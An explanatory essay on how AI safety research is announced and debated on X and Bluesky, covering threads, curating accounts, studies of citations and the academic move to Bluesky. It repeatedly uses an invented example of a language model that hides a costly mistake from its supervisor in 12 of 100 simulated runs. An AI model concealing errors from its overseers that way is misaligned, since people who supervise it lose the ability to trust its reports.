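# Announcing and Debating AI Safety Research on Social Media

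## What happens when a safety finding is announced on social media

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm, through accident, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Researchers in universities, non-profit groups and AI companies publish most of it online and commonly announce new results on social media, mainly on X (Twitter until 2023). Part of the conversation takes place on Bluesky, a smaller rival that works much as Twitter used to. Many people who hear of a finding, including other researchers, first learn of it from the post and often read nothing else about it.

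A finding usually starts as a paper or report. One of its authors summarises it on X, colleagues and specialist accounts share the summary, others argue about it, and newsletters and newspapers cover the finding. The order varies, and plenty of findings reach only the author's followers.

An invented example helps show what details a finding can lose on social media. A team gives a language model a simulated office job and arranges for it to make a costly mistake. In 12 out of 100 runs, the model leaves the mistake out of its report to the supervisor. The team's instructions included the line "finish the task whatever it takes". When the team deletes that line, the model leaves the mistake out in 1 run out of 100.

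### The paper and the thread

The first public document is usually a preprint, a paper released before experts have reviewed it for a journal or conference. Most AI safety preprints go on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. AI companies also publish on their own websites. They release a major new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests, abilities and risks that can run to hundreds of pages. At this point, only the document's authors and any colleagues they asked for comments have read all of it.

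A safety finding should be reported with all the conditions of the experiment, but even a willing reader remembers few of them. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, a guide for machine learning researchers, warns that readers "will rarely take away more than a few sentences". It recommends putting about as much effort into the abstract as into the introduction, the figures, or everything else combined, because so many more people read the abstract.

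An author then writes a thread, which X defines as a series of connected posts from one person. The first post normally gives the main result, perhaps with a chart, and later posts give the method, the caveats and the link. The author knows when the result held and when it did not, but a reader may not, because anyone can share the first post without the rest, and someone scrolling past may see only that one. In the invented case, the first post might read "AI agents hide their mistakes from their supervisors", with the line about finishing the task whatever it takes in post six.

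That opening post also changes the kind of claim being made. The same guide separates existence claims (something happened at least once) from systematic claims (it happens across a wide range of settings). The experiment supports an existence claim, but the post sounds like a systematic one. According to the guide, stronger statements make more interesting papers, but authors should not overclaim for clicks. A post of a few dozen words has even less room for qualifications than a paper does.

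Sometimes the thread appears before the full paper or report, which is called a thread-first release. Readers then have nothing to check the summary against, and they form opinions on the first day without seeing the methods section.

### Reposts and recommendations

Colleagues usually repost the announcement next, which shows it unaltered to their own followers. Some of them have read the paper, perhaps in draft, while others have read only the thread or the top of it. Followers cannot tell from a repost how much the colleague has read.

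Sharing without reading is common elsewhere. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links, from 2017 to 2020, and found that in about 75% of cases people had shared a link without clicking on it. Those links were to news and public affairs, and researchers may well take more care when sharing a paper in their own subfield. According to X's *How to Repost*, users who are about to repost an article they have not opened may get a prompt, which they can ignore, asking if they want to read it first.

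Curating accounts, which regularly share other people's new papers with a large audience, post so many that there is little time for close reading. *Position* (2024), a paper on influencers in machine learning, covers two such accounts, one with 9,171 distinct papers and the other with 1,273. An earlier example is Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who was tweeting more than 20 arXiv links a day in 2017. In HackerNoon's *Training a neural network to keep up with the latest ML papers*, a programmer describes building a model to predict Brundage's choices from titles, abstracts and authors' names alone. The model identified 60% of the papers he tweeted, and 70% of its picks were papers he had tweeted. Brundage may have read further than the abstracts, but much of his selection could be predicted without the full text.

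A curator's post is decent evidence that a paper looked interesting to someone with good taste. Followers can easily take it as a sign that someone has checked the experiment, though it is poor evidence of that.

A feed-ranking algorithm decides which posts a user sees and in what order. Someone who follows an author may not see the thread, and someone who follows nobody involved may see it without knowing who the author is.

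### Replies, quote-posts and views

Anyone who disagrees can reply or write a quote-post. A reply appears under the original post, where people who open that post may find it. A quote-post repeats the original with a comment added and goes to the critic's own followers. X does not automatically bring the original author into the conversation when people answer a quote-post, so a dispute can run for hours among people who have seen only one post of the thread, without the person who ran the experiment. Critics also leave out the experiment's conditions. For example, a critic might easily quote-post the invented result with "They told it to do this", which is wrong because nobody told the model to conceal anything.

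Most posts about scientific papers get no replies or quote-posts, so a lack of objections under a thread is weak evidence that anybody looked for problems.

The most visible measure of success is the view count. X's *About view counts* defines it as the total number of times a post has been viewed, including repeat views by the same person and the author's own. X similarly tells developers that an impression means the post appeared on a user's screen. A post with a million views has reached fewer than a million people if any of them saw it twice, and the count does not measure how many people read the thread or the paper.

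Clicks would be more informative. In *How is science clicked on Twitter?*, Fang, Costas and colleagues (2021) counted them using Bitly, a link shortener that records clicks. Their data covered over 1.1 million Bitly links to scientific publications, tweeted up to October 2017. Twitter users never clicked on 49.5% of the links, and about 90% got ten clicks or fewer. Links in mathematics and computer science did slightly worse than average, with 47.6% getting at least one click. People who did click may only have glanced at the abstract.

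These tweets are old and mostly about biomedical papers, and a much-discussed AI safety preprint would surely exceed the average. The timing of the clicks matters more here. For links clicked only from Twitter, over 60% of the clicks came by the day after the first tweet. If that pattern still holds, most people who will ever open a paper from the platform will have done so before a correction posted on the third day.

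### Newsletters and the press

Newsletter writers and journalists who cover AI watch the same feeds. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* describes how people in AI debate and explain developments on X before other media catch up. It traces one "ferocious news cycle" in September 2026 to posts by two Anthropic employees. A specialist newsletter writer may well have read the paper. A general reporter on deadline might have the thread, the company's blog post and a quotation from an outside expert, and the editor writes the headline from the reporter's article.

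By then the hypothetical result could be reported as "AI lies to its boss", without the 12 in 100 figure, the instruction, or the comparison without that instruction. This can happen without anyone lying. People then post a link to the article on the platform, where others can share it for the headline.

### Why safety research depends on this route

AI safety researchers rely on preprints and social media threads more than researchers in other sciences do, partly because their results go out of date quickly. A test describes one model, which its developer may replace within months, and peer review can take just as long. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of research on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), draws on 50 papers, 45 of them from 2024 to 2026. Only 10 of the 50 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, so a reader who waited for review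 would have missed 37 preprints and 3 releases by laboratories or projects.

A good deal of safety work is never published in a journal. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, acknowledges this among its limitations. It notes that preprint archives are often the first outlet, that companies release their own research, and that some of the central discussions take place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers and amateurs post essays and results. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which counts safety papers from leading companies and universities, had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own sites because OpenAlex, a large open database of scholarship, omits papers published there. It left system cards out of the count. When work appears in neither a journal nor a standard database,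 the author's social media post serves as the publication notice.

The audience also includes legislators, officials and campaigners, who want evidence about AI now and do not wait for peer review. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on possible AI rules sent to US federal agencies by companies, universities, campaign groups and individuals. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints. Fewer than half of the distinct preprints had since been published in a peer-reviewed venue, though some were recent and may still be. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints. The paper also reports Suh and Byrne's finding that the preprint share of citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

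None of this shows where the commenters first found the papers, and many probably found them by searching or through colleagues. But it does mean that an unreviewed result can reach a regulator's files while people are still arguing about it online. Companies also have their own reasons to publish quickly. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) lists shaping public narratives and attracting talent among the benefits of preprints for industry, and notes that many company preprints get substantial press coverage before any formal review.

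### How machine learning came to Twitter

Scientists were tweeting about arXiv preprints by the start of the 2010s. *How the Scientific Community Reacts to Newly Submitted Preprints* (2012) compared these tweets with downloads and early citations, and found that all three tended to rise together. In machine learning, the habit grew as the number of papers did. By 2017 researchers were posting hundreds of preprints a week, and one programmer who wrote for HackerNoon was following dozens of Twitter accounts, along with newsletters such as Jack Clark's Import AI, to find the ones worth reading. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) observed that readers of the field's papers increasingly included students, journalists and policymakers, and warned that flawed scholarship could mislead the public. *Evolving Methods for Evaluating and Disseminating Computing Research* (2020)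 was more positive, saying that sharing on Twitter and Facebook had greatly increased conversation about results, and that short posts let people follow subjects they would otherwise have no time for.

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Axios points out that the people in the AI race that followed were already connected on the platform when a much larger public became interested in what they said.

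Much of the AI world stayed on Twitter (now X), but many scientists in other fields were looking to leave. Some tried Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) found that posts about the move got more likes on Twitter than on Mastodon, which suggests that much of the audience had stayed on Twitter. A larger migration followed the US election of November 2024, when millions of users moved to Bluesky within weeks, according to *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025). Shiffman and Wester (2025) give their conclusion in their title, *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*.

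### The decisions, in order

A researcher announcing a finding first has to decide whether the goal is for people to see it, read it or cite it, since these may take different amounts of effort. The researcher then chooses a platform and considers which curating accounts or daily paper lists (pages that rank each day's new preprints) might spread the work further. After that, the researcher words the thread, taking most care to include in the first post any condition without which the result would be misleading. If a company is involved, the thread also has to fit with a blog post, a video and perhaps coverage by reporters who received the paper in advance, and someone should ask beforehand which detail a newspaper would take out of context.

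After posting a thread, the author has to decide which critics to answer and how to get a correction to people who saw only the original post. A reader who sees the claim in a feed has to decide whether to open the paper, what to check in it, and whether to repost the claim before opening or checking the paper. Over time, researchers have to work out how much of their working time to spend on keeping up a following, and whether public argument on these platforms is changing anyone's mind for good reasons.

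## Whether attention brings readers and citations

Getting people to see a paper is much easier than getting them to read or cite it. Someone who sees a post may click through to the paper's web page and download a copy. Citations often come a year or more later. Nobody can directly count how many people read a paper. People download papers they never open, and some authors cite papers after reading only the abstract.

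Few views of a post about a paper lead to a click on its link. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024) tracked 11 life scientists' posts about new papers. Most of the scientists had more than 5,000 followers. On average, a post got 2,973 views in 30 days and 18 clicks on its link, or about one click for every 160 views. A large following did not guarantee clicks. The account with the most followers, about 39,000 at the start, averaged two clicks a post, while one with about 10,000 averaged 54.

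### The main study of machine learning papers

The best evidence on machine learning comes from *Position*, the 2024 paper on influencers by Iain Weissburg and colleagues. Only two curating accounts, AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki (@arankomatsuzaki), met their criteria, which excluded accounts focused on self-promotion. Half of the papers these accounts shared had been on arXiv for less than a day, and 95% for less than a week. The data cover December 2018 to October 2023, before the large migration to Bluesky.

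Comparing the shared papers with all other papers would be misleading, because both accounts choose what to share. The researchers therefore looked for a matched control for each shared paper, meaning an unshared paper that closely resembled it. They matched on nine covariates, which are characteristics that might affect citations:

- the year, the venue and whether the paper was free to read
- the number of authors
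- the first author's citation count and h-index (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each)
- the highest citation count and the highest h-index among all the authors
- the topic

Paired papers had to have the same year and venue, and their figures for authors had to fall within the same broad bands. Every paper in the sample was free to access, so the pairs could not differ in that respect. To match topics, the researchers used a language model that turns a title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and paired the papers whose lists were closest. This produced 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki.

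The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, about 1.7 times the median of 14 for their controls. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, about 2.6 times the median of 12 for theirs. The abstract's figure of two to three times is therefore too high for AK. With this many papers, chance is not a plausible explanation for either gap.

But the shared papers might have been better. To check, the researchers looked up peer reviewers' scores from eight major machine learning conferences. They found scores for both papers in only 939 of 7,222 pairs, and in those pairs the shared papers did not score detectably higher. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one, was above 0.2, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Weissburg and colleagues conclude that they had effectively controlled for quality. That seems too strong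 to me, because a real difference can be too small to detect, and 87% of the pairs had no scores to compare.

### Correcting for differences that matching missed

Matching can deal only with characteristics that somebody has measured. To correct for hidden ones, such as novelty, the researchers used the review scores a second time. A score should reflect how good a paper is, but it should not depend on whether AK tweeted the paper. Any advantage that shared papers have in review scores must then come from something other than sharing, so the researchers subtract it from the advantage in citations:

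ATET = E[Y − N | shared] − E[Y − N | not shared]

- **ATET** is the "average treatment effect on the treated", which here means the average effect of sharing on the papers that the two accounts shared.
- **E[… | shared]** is the average over the shared papers, and **E[… | not shared]** is the average over their controls.
- **Y** is 1 if a paper's citation count is above a chosen threshold, such as the median, and 0 if not.
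- **N** is 1 if a paper's average review score is above a chosen threshold, and 0 if not.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 100 shared papers, 60 are highly cited and 52 have high review scores. Of 100 controls, 40 are highly cited and 48 have high review scores. The average of Y − N is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 for the shared papers and 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 for the controls, so the ATET is 0.08 − (−0.08) = 0.16. The groups differ by 20 percentage points in citations and 4 points in review scores, and the remaining 16 points are the estimated effect of sharing.

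In the real data, before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be above the median for citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected estimates were smaller but all still significantly above zero.

*Position* infers from these figures that sharing does less for very highly cited papers. That is true in percentage points, but the gap there is limited because only a tenth of papers can be in the top tenth. If the two groups were the same size and shared one threshold, a 9-point gap would mean that 14.5% of shared papers reached the top tenth, against 5.5% of controls, or 2.6 times as many. The 19-point gap at the median would mean only 1.5 times as many.

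### What the correction can miss

The correction works only if the hidden differences affect review scores and citations equally, and novelty and hype may well not do so. A paper on a newly fashionable subject can collect citations quickly even if its reviewers thought the experiments were weak. Suppose that, in the invented example, hype added 15 points to the shared papers' citation advantage but only 4 points to their advantage in review scores. The formula would then put the effect of sharing at 16 points, when the true effect was 5.

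Among accepted papers, review scores are generally a poor guide to citations. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, found a correlation of 0.193 across 15,002 papers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's largest conferences, it was 0.103. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found no correlation among papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.43 among accepted papers at ICLR, another large conference, but its sample had only 126 papers, including rejected ones.

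A weak correlation between review scores and citations suggests that much of what gets a paper cited is missing from its review score, and a curator with good taste may be able to spot some of it. The correction could still work, since luck affects both scores and citations.

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, examined 20.9 million papers published from 2012 to 2019 and the Twitter posts of 477,000 scientists. The scientists, especially those with many followers, tended to tweet about papers that were highly cited for their field and year. Twitter users in general also favoured novel papers. The preference for highly cited work held even for papers tweeted in the year they were published, before most of their citations had come. Scientists may recognise important papers early, tweets may bring citations,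 or both may be true. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

Other differences may remain between the shared papers and their controls. The nine covariates do not include whether a paper's code was released. Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GitScholar*, found that AI papers with more stars on GitHub, where programmers publish and bookmark code, tended to have more citations a year after publication (a correlation of 0.374). The covariates also leave out the authors' institutions, because affiliation data were too patchy. This omission matters if the two accounts favoured work from large technology companies, because *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by such companies have more impact in citations.

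### Whose papers the two accounts shared

From 2018 to 2021, both accounts shared mostly papers with US affiliations, and the mix of countries changed little, even though the US share of all AI preprints fell slightly and China's rose. But many of the shared papers had no known affiliation, and someone who works abroad for an American company may count as American.

Men made up 80% of the first authors of papers AK shared and 81% of those Komatsuzaki shared, counting only authors whose gender a prediction tool could classify. *Position* compares this with a survey of US computing departments, where men made up 77% of new PhDs and 76% of faculty. The difference is small, and the tool may be less accurate for non-Western names.

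The findings on institutions are more limited. The paper's maps show large clusters in the United States and Europe, but they count distinct institutions rather than the papers from each, so they cannot show whether a few famous laboratories dominate. AK did share some authors' work often, including 85 papers by Sergey Levine and 82 by Furu Wei.

### Randomised trials in other fields

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which papers to promote, so good papers are as likely to end up in the control group as in the promoted group. The published trials come from the life sciences and medicine.

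Branch and colleagues ran one of the most careful experiments on whether tweeting about papers increases their downloads and citations. Each of 11 scientists chose a journal. In each of ten rounds, a coordinator picked five of its new papers at random, and the scientist tweeted about one and did not tweet about the other four. This gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls. In the five journals with download data, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. The advantage then became smaller and less consistent. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 12% more citations on Google Scholar, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157).

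The researchers conclude that the average scientist should not expect a detectable increase in citations. They also suggest that the scientific literature is resilient to attention gaming, which goes beyond their evidence. They estimate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers, three times as many as they had, to detect a true increase of 12%.

In the #TweetTheJournal trial, Betz, Giordano and colleagues (2023) tested whether promoting articles from a cardiology journal's Twitter/X account brought them more attention. They posted four times about each promoted article from the account, which had 416 followers in late 2023. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, they report no detectable effect on citations or on how many people saved the articles in Mendeley, a program for managing references.

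Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, tested a single post per article and found no effect on website visits, downloads or citations. Citations varied far more between articles than they had assumed when planning the trial, so the trial was less likely to detect an effect than they had intended. In an earlier campaign by the same journal, promoted articles seemed to get more visits and downloads, but editors had chosen which articles to promote.

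In 2020, a network of thoracic surgeons reported a much larger effect from a trial. The network, which had about 53,000 followers in total, tweeted 56 of 112 articles. Within a year, the tweeted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the controls.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who specialises in citation data, doubted this. In *Intention to Tweet*, Davis (2020) pointed out that the surgeons had not said where their citation counts came from. He could find tweets about only 23 of the 56 articles, though a reader later posted a link to what they said was the full set. The surgeons declined to share their data, so Davis rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in one of their earlier papers. His reanalysis (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2020) found that the list included 16 editorials and 3 reviews, although the surgeons' own rules excluded both. It found no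 significant difference in citations, with or without those articles.

The surgeons replied that Davis had counted citations at a different time. In *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, Davis (2020) answered that citations accumulate, so a lead of 2.4 citations after one year should still have been visible later. The control papers could conceivably have caught up, but without the original data there is little reason to rely on the reported effect.

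| Trial | Promoted and control papers | Downloads, promoted v control | Average citations, promoted v control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and colleagues | 110 and 440 | 3.9 times as many on the first day | 13.4 v 12.0 after three years |
| Betz and colleagues | 80 and 82 | Not measured | 1 v 1 after about a year (medians) |
| Vieli and colleagues | 89 and 88 | 256 v 261 after two years | 5.35 v 7.09 after two years |
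| Thoracic surgery, as published | 56 and 56 | Not given | 3.1 v 0.7 gained in one year |
| Thoracic surgery, reanalysed by The Scholarly Kitchen | 56 and 56 | Not given | 5.5 v 4.9 after about 2.4 years |

Branch and colleagues also describe a larger trial by European cardiology journals, which covered 694 articles and reported 12% more citations for those promoted on Twitter. The tweets came with a day's free access to the articles, which may itself have led to citations. Davis argued that the result would not have been statistically significant under a more suitable method. Davis also alleged p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, in an update to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fill in the Blank Leads to More Citations* (2022).

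Leaving aside the disputed thoracic result, much of this evidence is compatible with either an increase of about a tenth or no increase. Nothing in these trials resembles the gaps in machine learning, where the median was 70% higher for one account and 160% higher for the other.

### Joining a platform

These trials tested one or a few posts about a paper, and having an account for years might do more. In *Social Media Participation and Scholarly Success in Law*, Nyarko and Pozen (2025) compared US law professors who joined Twitter with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other professors chosen to resemble them. They estimate that joining increased citations by an average of 22% a year, with larger gains for people who often posted about their own work. Citations to articles published before the professors joined fell, so newer work may have gained some citations that would otherwise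 have gone to older work.

The professors chose when to join, and some may have joined just as their careers were taking off. Law is also unusual. In a passage quoted in Leiter Reports' *How to increase citations to your scholarship and improve article placement?* (2025), Nyarko and Pozen suggest that legal authors have more freedom over whom to cite, and that the students who edit most law journals pay more attention to social media. Machine learning has no such student editors, but its authors can often choose which of many similar recent papers to cite.

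### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that AK and Komatsuzaki had many more followers than the accounts in earlier research. Promotion by prominent people can increase views. In a randomised experiment, views rose by 400% when senior economists quote-posted job candidates' papers, according to the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI). Who the followers are probably matters too. Branch and colleagues note that scientists with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many from the general public as from science, and members of the public rarely write papers. People who follow an account devoted to new machine learning preprints are more likely to write papers themselves.

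Machine learning also produces more papers than anyone can keep up with. Guandalino and colleagues counted about 95,000 AI preprints in the year to June 2025, or roughly 260 a day. The neurosurgery journal published 215 articles in just over four months, few enough for a specialist to look through every title. A recommendation has more influence when readers would otherwise never come across the paper.

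Timing may add to this. The two machine learning accounts usually shared a preprint within days, when other researchers could still cite it in papers they were about to submit. Those early citations could lead more people to it. The journal articles promoted in the trials had already been through peer review, and were in fields where citations build up more slowly.

The trials could have missed a small effect because they had limited statistical power. *Position* had more than 7,000 pairs and could detect much smaller differences, but a large sample does not remove bias. If curators prefer papers that would have done well anyway, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that preference.

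The studies also measured the effect on different kinds of papers. The trials by Branch and colleagues and Vieli and colleagues promoted papers chosen at random, whereas the ATET concerns papers that a curator already considered worth sharing. Promotion could greatly help an excellent paper that few people would otherwise have found, but barely help a dull one. AK and Komatsuzaki probably brought papers extra citations, but fewer than the medians suggest. An author with a few hundred followers is unlikely to get a similar benefit from posting a thread.

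### The missing study

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether social media attention causes citations for machine learning papers, and none from any year appears to do so for AI safety papers. The closest recent work is by Guandalino and colleagues, who compared likes on tweets about arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019 with citations a year later. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.103), and close to zero (0.035) among papers with at least one like. GitHub stars from the same period had a stronger correlation with citations (0.259). The tweets are old and a correlation would not show causation, but the result is a reason not to use likes to predict citations.

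Citations may also be the wrong measure for some safety papers, such as those meant for engineers at AI companies or officials drafting rules. These readers may use a finding without writing a paper that cites it.

Someone with a curating account could run the missing trial with little effort. They would list the papers they wanted to share, toss a coin for each one, and post only those that came up heads. AK shared an average of about 155 papers a month during the study, so an account that active could cover several hundred papers in well under a year, though the citations would take longer to arrive. Other accounts would share some of the papers that came up tails, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

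## Choosing among X, Bluesky and other platforms

In late 2026, a safety researcher who wants staff at AI companies to see a finding should still post it on X. Bluesky is more useful for reaching academics in the humanities and social sciences, and people who distrust the AI industry. Most research on the move from X to Bluesky covers academics in all fields, but computer scientists were among those less likely to move.

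### How many academics moved

The largest study comes from Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*. They took 276,431 academics with Twitter accounts and searched for the same people among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. By 10 December 2024, 18% of the academics had opened a Bluesky account. Among those who had used Twitter at all since the start of 2024, the figure was 27%. It varied a lot by field:

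| Field | Opened a Bluesky account |
|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 31.3% |
| Social sciences | 26.8% |
| Engineering and computer science | 15.7% |
| Physical sciences | 14.6% |
| Medicine and health | 13.3% |

Most academics who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts. By early 2025, 18.6% of joiners had deleted theirs, compared with 11.5% of academics who had not joined. Joiners were, however, less likely than non-joiners to have become inactive on X. Heavy users of X were more likely to join Bluesky than light users. Quelle and colleagues interpret this as hedging, in which people with a large following on X had the most to lose if it got worse, so they started building a second following on Bluesky.

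The study does not separate machine learning from the rest of engineering and computer science. It mainly covers established, full-time academics, so it leaves out most company staff and independent researchers, who do much of the work in AI safety. One result seems to point the other way, since AI was one of the three posting topics most strongly associated with joining Bluesky, even after adjusting for field. But that result covers academics in every subject and does not separate people who build AI systems from people who object to them.

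### How the move spread

When two friends join a platform in the same week, one may have influenced the other, or both may have reacted to the same news. Quelle and colleagues used a court order to separate these explanations. The order suspended access to X in Brazil on 30 August 2024, and many Brazilian academics joined Bluesky. It did not apply to academics in other countries, but some of them followed many Brazilians. Those who followed four or more became over 7% more likely to join Bluesky than those who followed none, and about two-thirds of the increase came in the first week.

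The researchers also paired academics whose contacts had just joined with similar academics whose contacts had not. Academics with a contact who had joined the day before were more than twice as likely to join that day. The effect largely disappeared within a week. It was strongest when the two people followed each other. When only one followed the other, academics generally responded more to accounts they followed than to accounts that followed them. This makes sense, because people notice when someone they read every day starts posting elsewhere, but may not notice a silent follower leaving. If the same pattern holds for AI researchers, they have little reason to move while the people they read at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep posting on X.

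The "simple contagion" in the paper's title means each contact who joins separately raises a person's chance of joining, much as each infected contact raises the chance of catching a cold. In complex contagion, a person waits until several contacts, or a certain share of them, have joined. If one contact joining gives someone a 2% chance of following under simple contagion, three give a chance of 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Under complex contagion with a threshold of three, the first two contacts make no difference.

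To find out which was more common, Quelle and colleagues simulated migrations of each type and trained a classifier on them. The classifier attributed 63.6% of the real moves to simple contagion, 31.8% to outside events such as the US election, and 3.6% to complex contagion. These shares depend on how realistic the simulations were, though a separate statistical test also supported simple contagion.

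Their explanation is that people could keep both accounts. Trying Bluesky took little effort, so nobody had to persuade a whole field to go at once. But giving up X means losing whatever part of the audience stays there. Neuroscientists seem to have left X together, though nothing similar appears to have happened in AI. In The Transmitter's *Huge influx of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky*, a postdoctoral fellow, Kelsey Nemec, recalls staying on Twitter because "you'd truly miss out on things if you weren't on it", and feeling free to leave once many colleagues left after the 2024 election.

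### What the survey and the post counts add

Shiffman and Wester give a much bleaker picture of X. Of the 813 scientists and science educators in their survey, 39.9% had deleted their Twitter accounts, 48.0% had kept them but used them much less or not at all, and only 11.4% were still active. Among those who had used Twitter for professional networking, 76.4% said it had become much less useful for that.

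However, the survey was open only to people who had used Twitter and were now using Bluesky, which excluded scientists who had stayed on X without trying Bluesky and those who had given up both. Shiffman, who had already advised scientists to abandon Twitter, also recruited respondents through his own accounts and those of well-connected colleagues. The survey helps explain why people who moved were pleased with the change, but it cannot show what share of scientists moved, so its title's claim about scientists in general goes too far.

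Counts of posts do not have this problem, though most combine all fields. Times Higher Education's *X's dominance 'over' as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* (2025) reports an analysis by Digital Science, a research data company. In March 2025, for the first time, more posts on Bluesky than on X linked to research published that year. X still had far more posts about research of any age. Times Higher Education's *X's Altmetric hegemony 'ending', with Bluesky 'clear alternative'* (2025) describes a study of almost 15,000 publications. Between January 2024 and March 2025, many fewer accounts discussed them on Bluesky than on X, but the number on Bluesky rose clearly around the US election. The publications came from multidisciplinary journals and journals of library and information science, and most AI safety work appears elsewhere.

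These counts date from around Bluesky's peak and may overstate its importance now. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that the Bluesky app averaged 22.1 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky's Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) quotes about 3 million daily users for July 2026, but warns readers to be very sceptical of such outside estimates. Axios quotes Similarweb's January figure for X as 125 million daily users, about 40 times as many. The estimates cover all users, and scientists may have stayed on Bluesky while others left.

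### Why AI researchers largely stayed on X

The network that AI researchers built on Twitter before ChatGPT stayed intact, and the people they most wanted to hear from kept posting there. Jacob Coxon, a researcher and one of the two Anthropic employees behind the news cycle of September 2026, announced his resignation in a thread about his safety concerns. According to Axios, the post got over 100 million views. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened an account in July, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta started posting again this year. Researchers at Chinese AI companies also use X to reach readers abroad. Live technology shows on X, including TBPN, which OpenAI bought, have an audience of AI insiders.

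Axios relies on prominent examples. A count of machine learning researchers active on each platform would be better evidence, but none appears to exist for 2026. The closest substitute is a list made by Digg, which relaunched as an AI news aggregator. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, Digg follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, whom it chose using X's data on who follows whom. Digg evidently thought X was a good place to find influential people in AI, but a list drawn from X doesn't show how many of them also use Bluesky.

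Some certainly have accounts there, including David Lindner, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, and Florian Tramèr, who studies the security of machine learning at ETH Zürich. A researcher can check when each of the 20 or 30 people who ought to see a particular finding last posted. This is better evidence of where to reach them than any of the national or global figures.

### The dispute over a million Bluesky posts

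Part of the AI community was trying Bluesky in November 2024, and a dispute that month put some of them off. On 26 November, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online, posted a million public Bluesky posts there for others to download. He had collected them from the "firehose", a public feed of all activity on Bluesky. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reports that he removed the dataset within a day and apologised for having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

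By then he had received hundreds of angry replies. Eugene Yan, who writes about machine learning, looked through them for *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* and found accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. The critics included artists and writers who did not want their work used to train AI, and people who posted adult material and may have worried about losing the ability to delete it. Yan estimates that these two groups made up only 10–20% of the critics. Most of the others posted about everyday life.

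Yan thought the accusation of theft was wrong, since the posts were public and anyone could use the firehose. He also pointed out that the dataset's description ruled out building bots and extracting personal information. But *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* quotes the same description as listing training and testing language models among the possible uses, which many of the artists objected to. Neil Brown, a lawyer interviewed for 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, rejected the idea that European data protection law makes personal data free for anyone to use once somebody has made it public. He added that the law would not necessarily apply to everyone who collected such data.

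People in AI disagreed too. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, thanked Bluesky users for raising the issue and called for informed consent. Others published bigger datasets in response, partly to provoke, including one of two million posts and another of 298 million. 404 Media contrasts these with an earlier research dataset of 235 million posts, whose creators had anonymised it and explained how people could ask to be removed.

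The blocklists probably matter more to someone announcing a paper. Any Bluesky user can compile a list of accounts, and other users can then mute or block everyone on it. Critics put many Hugging Face employees on anti-AI blocklists, along with Yan, who did not work there. Yan made his own list of accounts he considered both anti-AI and abusive. One of those accounts shared his list with about 20,000 followers, and strangers then left anti-AI comments under his Thanksgiving message.

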